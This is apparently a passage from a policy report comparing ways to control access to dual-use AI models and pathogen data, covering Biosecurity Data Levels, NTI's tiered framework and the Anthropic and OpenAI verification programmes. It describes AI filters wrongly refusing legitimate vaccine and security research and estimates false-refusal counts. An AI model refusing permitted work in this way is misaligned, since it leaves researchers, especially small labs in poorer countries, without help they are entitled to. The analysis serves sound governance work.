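Current evidence gives good reason to keep the parameters of the most capable hacking models private for several months, since those models are more capable than anything attackers can download and defenders can make some use of the time. The case is much weaker for a model that only matches what is already public. Open-weight biological models are harder to judge because the answer depends heavily on a very small probability that nobody has measured.

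Some of the disagreement is about power rather than misuse or research. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper and is now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone who cares most about preventing that could accept every estimate in this comparison and still want the parameters published.

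## Which rules guard against misuse and still let research through?

Instead of publishing a model or locking it away, a developer or government can give access only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is called verified access, and it could let a vaccine researcher get an answer that a filter would block for a stranger asking the same question. AI companies already run verified access programmes, but they don't seem to have published how many applicants they reject, and they describe no independent appeal. The one detailed plan that promises researchers both deadlines and appeals has not been put into practice.

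### Grading data by what a model could learn from it

A rule can apply to data before anyone trains a model on it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about viruses. The level depends on how much the data would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, so it doesn't correspond to the virus's biosafety level, which reflects how carefully a laboratory has to handle the virus.

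| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Users with managed access, whose activity the host logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or evade detection | Users with an accredited identity and a physical security key |
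| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity | Users with approval for a particular use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than known natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand, with extra checks such as facial recognition |

The upper levels mostly cover functional data, which link a change in a virus to its effect, such as whether antibodies still bind to the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such data because a mutation's effects are hard to predict from a genome alone.

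The evidence for this assumption is mixed. The protein model ESM3, like Evo 2, did poorly on virus tasks after its developers left virus data out of its training. Some of the team then trained Evo 2 further on genomes of viruses that infect people, and it got better at predicting which coronavirus variants escape immunity. This supports controlling virus data in general, but it is a problem for the grading, because training on genomes alone improved a prediction about function. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise this way.

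The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data. Data that is already public would stay public, which is sensible because nobody can recall the copies. Existing projects could therefore continue, but an attacker could also still train a model on today's public genomes. The rules would prevent more misuse as new data accumulated, if the new data were more useful for dangerous purposes than the old data.

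### Who would decide, and how quickly?

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough for scientists to apply without guessing, for instance by naming virus families and data quantities. The head of a research project would grade the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the grade. The board would review some of the more worrying experiments itself.

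Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines for these decisions and for requests to use the data, plus a right of appeal to a neutral body. They have seen that without these safeguards, committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and scientists can hardly ever appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how many days the deadlines should allow, so it is hard to tell how much delay their own system would cause.

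For level 3 and 4 data, a researcher would work in a trusted research environment. The data stay on secure computers, the researcher sends in a program to analyse them, and a checker examines the results before they leave. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. But analysing records takes far less computing power than training a large model, and Bloomfield and colleagues say large training runs might need special computing clusters.

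A vaccine group could train a model in this environment and use its predictions. But if it trained the model on the most hazardous data, it couldn't take the parameters out of the environment, so other scientists couldn't download the model to repeat the work. An auditor who wanted to inspect the model's internals would also have to apply for access.

Several of the proposed safeguards aren't ready. Watermarks meant to identify the source of a leak don't reliably survive editing. Software that flags unusual downloads lacks good records of normal behaviour and could raise false alarms about ordinary work. The plan for level 3 includes recognising users by how they type and move a cursor, but the software needs months of each person's activity first, and a visiting scientist might be leaving by then.

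Data controls could also make some restrictions on models unnecessary. If outsiders couldn't get the data that a developer had left out of an open-weight model's training, the developer could publish the model with more confidence. This works only for data that never became public.

### Would data levels have slowed the COVID-19 response?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who admires the proposal, tests it against the events of early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, groups around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

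Turner thinks level 3 or 4 might have covered much of this early research, including measurements of how mutations affect the virus's binding to cells and its escape from antibodies. The genome would probably have been level 1 data, which a vaccine designer could have obtained by registering. Registration need not take long. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that the virus database GISAID already requires registration with an institutional email address.

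Bloomfield and colleagues would remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. In a related article in *Science*, which Turner quotes, they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions.

Turner replies that the exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most. In January 2020 nobody knew that the outbreak would become a pandemic, and a panel might not have met. If officials had waited for the pandemic declaration, vaccine designers would have worked under restrictions for about two months after the first genome appeared. Turner doesn't estimate how much later the vaccines would have arrived, and no experiment could measure the delay.

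The exception also seems to cover only the pathogen behind the outbreak. Measurements from related viruses could help scientists understand a new virus, but those measurements would stay restricted unless a panel released them too.

Turner wants an exception that doesn't depend on bureaucratic deliberation. One way to provide it would be to let restrictions on data about a newly discovered human virus lapse as soon as a health authority reported a cluster of cases, unless the board acted to keep them. The disadvantage is that nobody could take the data back after the outbreak ended, and the virus would be one now known to spread among people.

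The US National Academies prefer a lighter approach, which Turner summarises in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). They would fund better biological data and monitor which datasets appear, without restricting data broadly. If a large new dataset linking viral genes to transmissibility appeared, officials would know that a more capable model might follow. Monitoring wouldn't delay a vaccine, but if the dataset was already public, officials would find it too late to control it.

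### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It grades biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins, and accounts for how people access them. Someone who downloads a whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, but the host keeps control when people use the model through an API. The framework therefore usually requires less checking for API access to a given tool than for a download.

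| Risk level, with an example | Checks before downloading the model | Checks before using it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins interact | None | None |
| 2: a broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identity and affiliation | None |
| 3: redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Identity, affiliation and a reason | Identity and affiliation |
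| 4: trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identity, affiliation and a specific project | Identity, affiliation and a reason |

To check identity and affiliation, the host could confirm an institutional email address. If users also need a reason, the host might video call them or look at a passport, and look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the host might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

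The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, would make these decisions. Carter and Butchello call for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied, but they don't set deadlines or describe an appeals process. They want hosts to accept peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. An auditor could cite this when asking for access to a model's parameters.

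Using a model through an API can help researchers as well as restrict them. The host supplies the computing power and can make the model easier to use, so a laboratory with one old computer may be better off with an API than with a free download. Researchers who want to inspect the model's internal activity still need its parameters.

Parts of this system already exist. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, through an online interface, while academics and other noncommercial users can download its parameters. Limiting downloads to noncommercial users suggests that Google DeepMind is also protecting its business. Misuse was the main concern when Microsoft worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, to arrange tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can get past DNA suppliers' safety checks.

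NTI's framework has weaknesses that its publication doesn't solve:

- Developers rate their own tools, mostly without expert help, and a low rating saves them work.
- A licence that forbids sharing a level 4 model can't stop a user from leaking it.
- Running the checks costs money that many academic developers don't have.

In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner adds from his experience on promotion committees that universities took years to start rewarding scientists for publishing open software. Most committees still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also require authors to share their tools openly. A young scientist who follows NTI's advice may have to pay for a server, spend time vetting strangers and get less credit for the work.

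Checking who applicants are cannot rule out misuse, because a real scientist can do dangerous research. The researchers whose chikungunya work Anthropic blocked might well have passed a check of their affiliation and publications. To stop them, a reviewer would have had to read their project plan and object to it, and NTI's framework requires a project plan only for downloading level 4 tools.

Even so, there is a good argument for checking people in biology. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters are poorly suited to the field because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. A dangerous protein may not resemble anything on any list. Their alternative, also only a proposal, is three tiers of customer checks inspired by anti-money-laundering rules.

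### Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders

Companies didn't wait for a common framework. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the filters on several Claude models, including Mythos 5.2, for security professionals. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
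| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and building exploits | Two weeks, but currently slower because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | None |

The lowest tier is fairly easy to enter. An independent researcher needs a paid account, a government photo ID, a phone with a camera and a description of the work. The tier covers malware analysis, one of the tasks that older models refused most often in the student cyber defence competition.

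Red Team Access requires much more paperwork. The organisation has to confirm that it does background checks, controls its own devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs one recognised proof of competence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. A firm less than a year old with no recognised proof can't qualify, however good its staff are, but it can use the lower tier while it waits.

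Anthropic doesn't describe an appeal for rejected applicants, but they can apply again after seven days. If the company met its targets, an applicant accepted on the second attempt would wait about 11 days for Defense Access (2 + 7 + 2) and 35 for Red Team Access (14 + 7 + 14). Anthropic doesn't give actual waiting times or a rejection rate. It can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

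Users approved under Anthropic's programme may still be blocked from doing permitted work, but they can report suspected false positives through a form, according to a copy of an e-mail from Anthropic (2026) posted on another company's website. The programme also leaves the biology filters in place. A firm that protects other people's systems needs a separate approval to use its access for customers, which has a target time of about a week.

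Some rejections have little to do with the applicant's conduct. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) includes among its reasons for rejection the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. These are reasonable concerns about a security team in a country whose government could seize its account. But the team can't resolve them by submitting better evidence, so being allowed to reapply helps it little.

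The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. The tier's first members come from Project Glasswing, which expanded in June. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, named 15 countries outside the United States with new members. The list included India, Japan and much of western Europe, but no low-income country and none in Africa or Latin America.

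### Programmes for life scientists

Biologists have had to wait longer than security teams for access. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists worldwide 10,000 free or discounted seats, but those in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus-class models for professional research, because Fable, the stronger model, blocked such work. By then Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate programme for life scientists, which it developed with the US government.

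This Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with filters designed for biological research, while its other safeguards stay on. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September, and the company was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for the newer Mythos 5.2. It doesn't appear to have published a list of eligible countries, a target for decisions or how many scientists it has admitted.

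OpenAI has several overlapping programmes. The broadest lets organisations apply to use the company's main models for biology, through a form called *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Permitted work includes vaccine development, diagnostics, public health and supervised teaching. Applicants have to show who they are, that they are authorised to sign for their organisation, and that the research fits its mission.

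Besides identity, the form's terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also pay costs that OpenAI owes to third parties if somebody uses the access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to do so. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. The form gives no waiting time and mentions no appeal.

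OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement. They apply through their account representative. In describing the program, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for people doing beneficial research. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything connected with making weapons.

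OpenAI also has a specialised model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. At its launch in April, the company offered it to select enterprise customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026), who had to be in the United States (Tarre, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI later began paying for selected developers to use it for work such as diagnostics, vaccines and early warning of epidemics (The Decoder, *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*). Free access removes the obstacle of cost, but developers still have to pass OpenAI's vetting.

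Verified access can prevent a large share of false refusals, but it doesn't help legitimate users who can't get verified. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly refuses 49,995 requests out of a million. Suppose that verified users sent 60% of those wrongly refused requests and that the company now answers nine in ten of them. That removes about 27,000 refusals (49,995 × 0.6 × 0.9). Of the 23,000 that remain, about 20,000 affect legitimate users without verification. If most of those users are students, newcomers and scientists in poorer countries, the average refusal rate will fall while the rate for these groups stays the same.

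### One small laboratory applies

A hypothetical university laboratory in a low-income country studies a local viral disease and wants to use AI to choose parts of the virus for a vaccine. It has four scientists, a few publications, a small grant and no security office.

Biosecurity Data Levels wouldn't affect a laboratory's use of genomes that are already public. But if the laboratory needed another group's new level 3 measurements, somebody would have to accredit its scientists' identities and approve their project, and it isn't clear who would do this for a laboratory abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure platform so that small laboratories can comply. Users might have to pay fees, but they could use the platform's computers instead of buying their own.

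The university would do best under NTI's framework. It could use tools at levels 1 and 2 through an API without any checks. For level 3 it would need an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of its affiliation, and for a level 4 download its grant documents might be enough. It would not need a security office at any of these levels. The most likely obstacle is a reviewer who has never heard of the university. Carter and Butchello recognise that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to review applications, which would help if the developer could afford to pay someone to do it.

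Anthropic's cyber programme might accept one of the scientists as an individual for defensive work, but it wouldn't lift any restrictions on biology. The head of the laboratory could get free seats with an Opus model under Anthropic's offer to scientists, but the model might refuse some of the vaccine work. The laboratory would have been ineligible for Mythos in September because of its location. It could apply now, but without knowing whether its country is eligible.

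The laboratory probably couldn't meet the insider-threat terms in OpenAI's biology form. The head of the laboratory could perhaps do the monitoring, but four colleagues who share every task can't easily separate duties or review one another's access. The university's lawyers might also refuse to agree to cover OpenAI's costs. The special access programme is even less suitable, because a small laboratory is unlikely to have a service agreement and an account representative.

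The laboratory would then have a strong reason to do what the Nigerian Lassa researcher did and use a less strict model. The vaccine work might continue, but nobody would check the user or watch for misuse. Strict entry conditions can therefore reduce oversight as well as research.

A sponsor could help a laboratory that can't show it is legitimate or provide monitoring itself. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could accept membership of a scientific network, or support from a common funder, as evidence that a user is legitimate. They mention that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to a broad and equitable platform for its own biological AI tools. If CEPI already knew the laboratory, it could vouch for the scientists and supply the monitoring. A laboratory with no connections would still need another way to get access.

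Government sponsorship may deter some scientists. Carter and Butchello heard that foreign researchers might hesitate to use a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists fear identifying themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

### How the designs compare

The table also lists four remedies for other kinds of restriction: Britain's testing defence for abuse imagery, safe harbours, cleaning and reissuing a dataset as LAION did, and periodic review of the select agent list.

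| Design | Who decides | Deadline and appeal | Where it fails | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Scientists, committees and a new board | Both promised, no number of days | Early in an outbreak | No, though secure environments work for health data |
| NTI's framework | Developer or host | Neither | Unfunded developers, leaked downloads | In parts |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Targets for most applications; reapply after seven days | New firms without recognised proof, some countries | Yes |
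| Anthropic's life sciences programme | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | None published | Slow opening outside the United States | Yes, since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's biology access | OpenAI | None published | Laboratories without security staff | Yes |
| Testing defence | British ministers | Awaiting regulations | No one can use it yet | No |
| Safe harbour | The company, or a legislature | Varies | Gives no deeper access | In a few companies |
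| Clean-and-reissue | The dataset's publisher | None; LAION took eight months | Needs lists of known illegal images | Yes, by LAION |
| Periodic review | The listing agency | Every two years by law, but *Brucella* took nearly five | Slow removals | Yes |

NTI's graded checks would combine well with the deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Most users would face no checks, a small laboratory could qualify without a security office, and a rejected scientist could appeal to someone outside the company. The main weakness would be that neither plan has funding for human reviewers and secure computers, which are expensive.

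The company programmes are the best source of evidence on whether checking people works, because they already accept and reject real applicants. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many people apply, what share are rejected and how long they typically wait, broken down by country and type of institution. They would also need to know how often verified users turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans, so it could publish these figures too.
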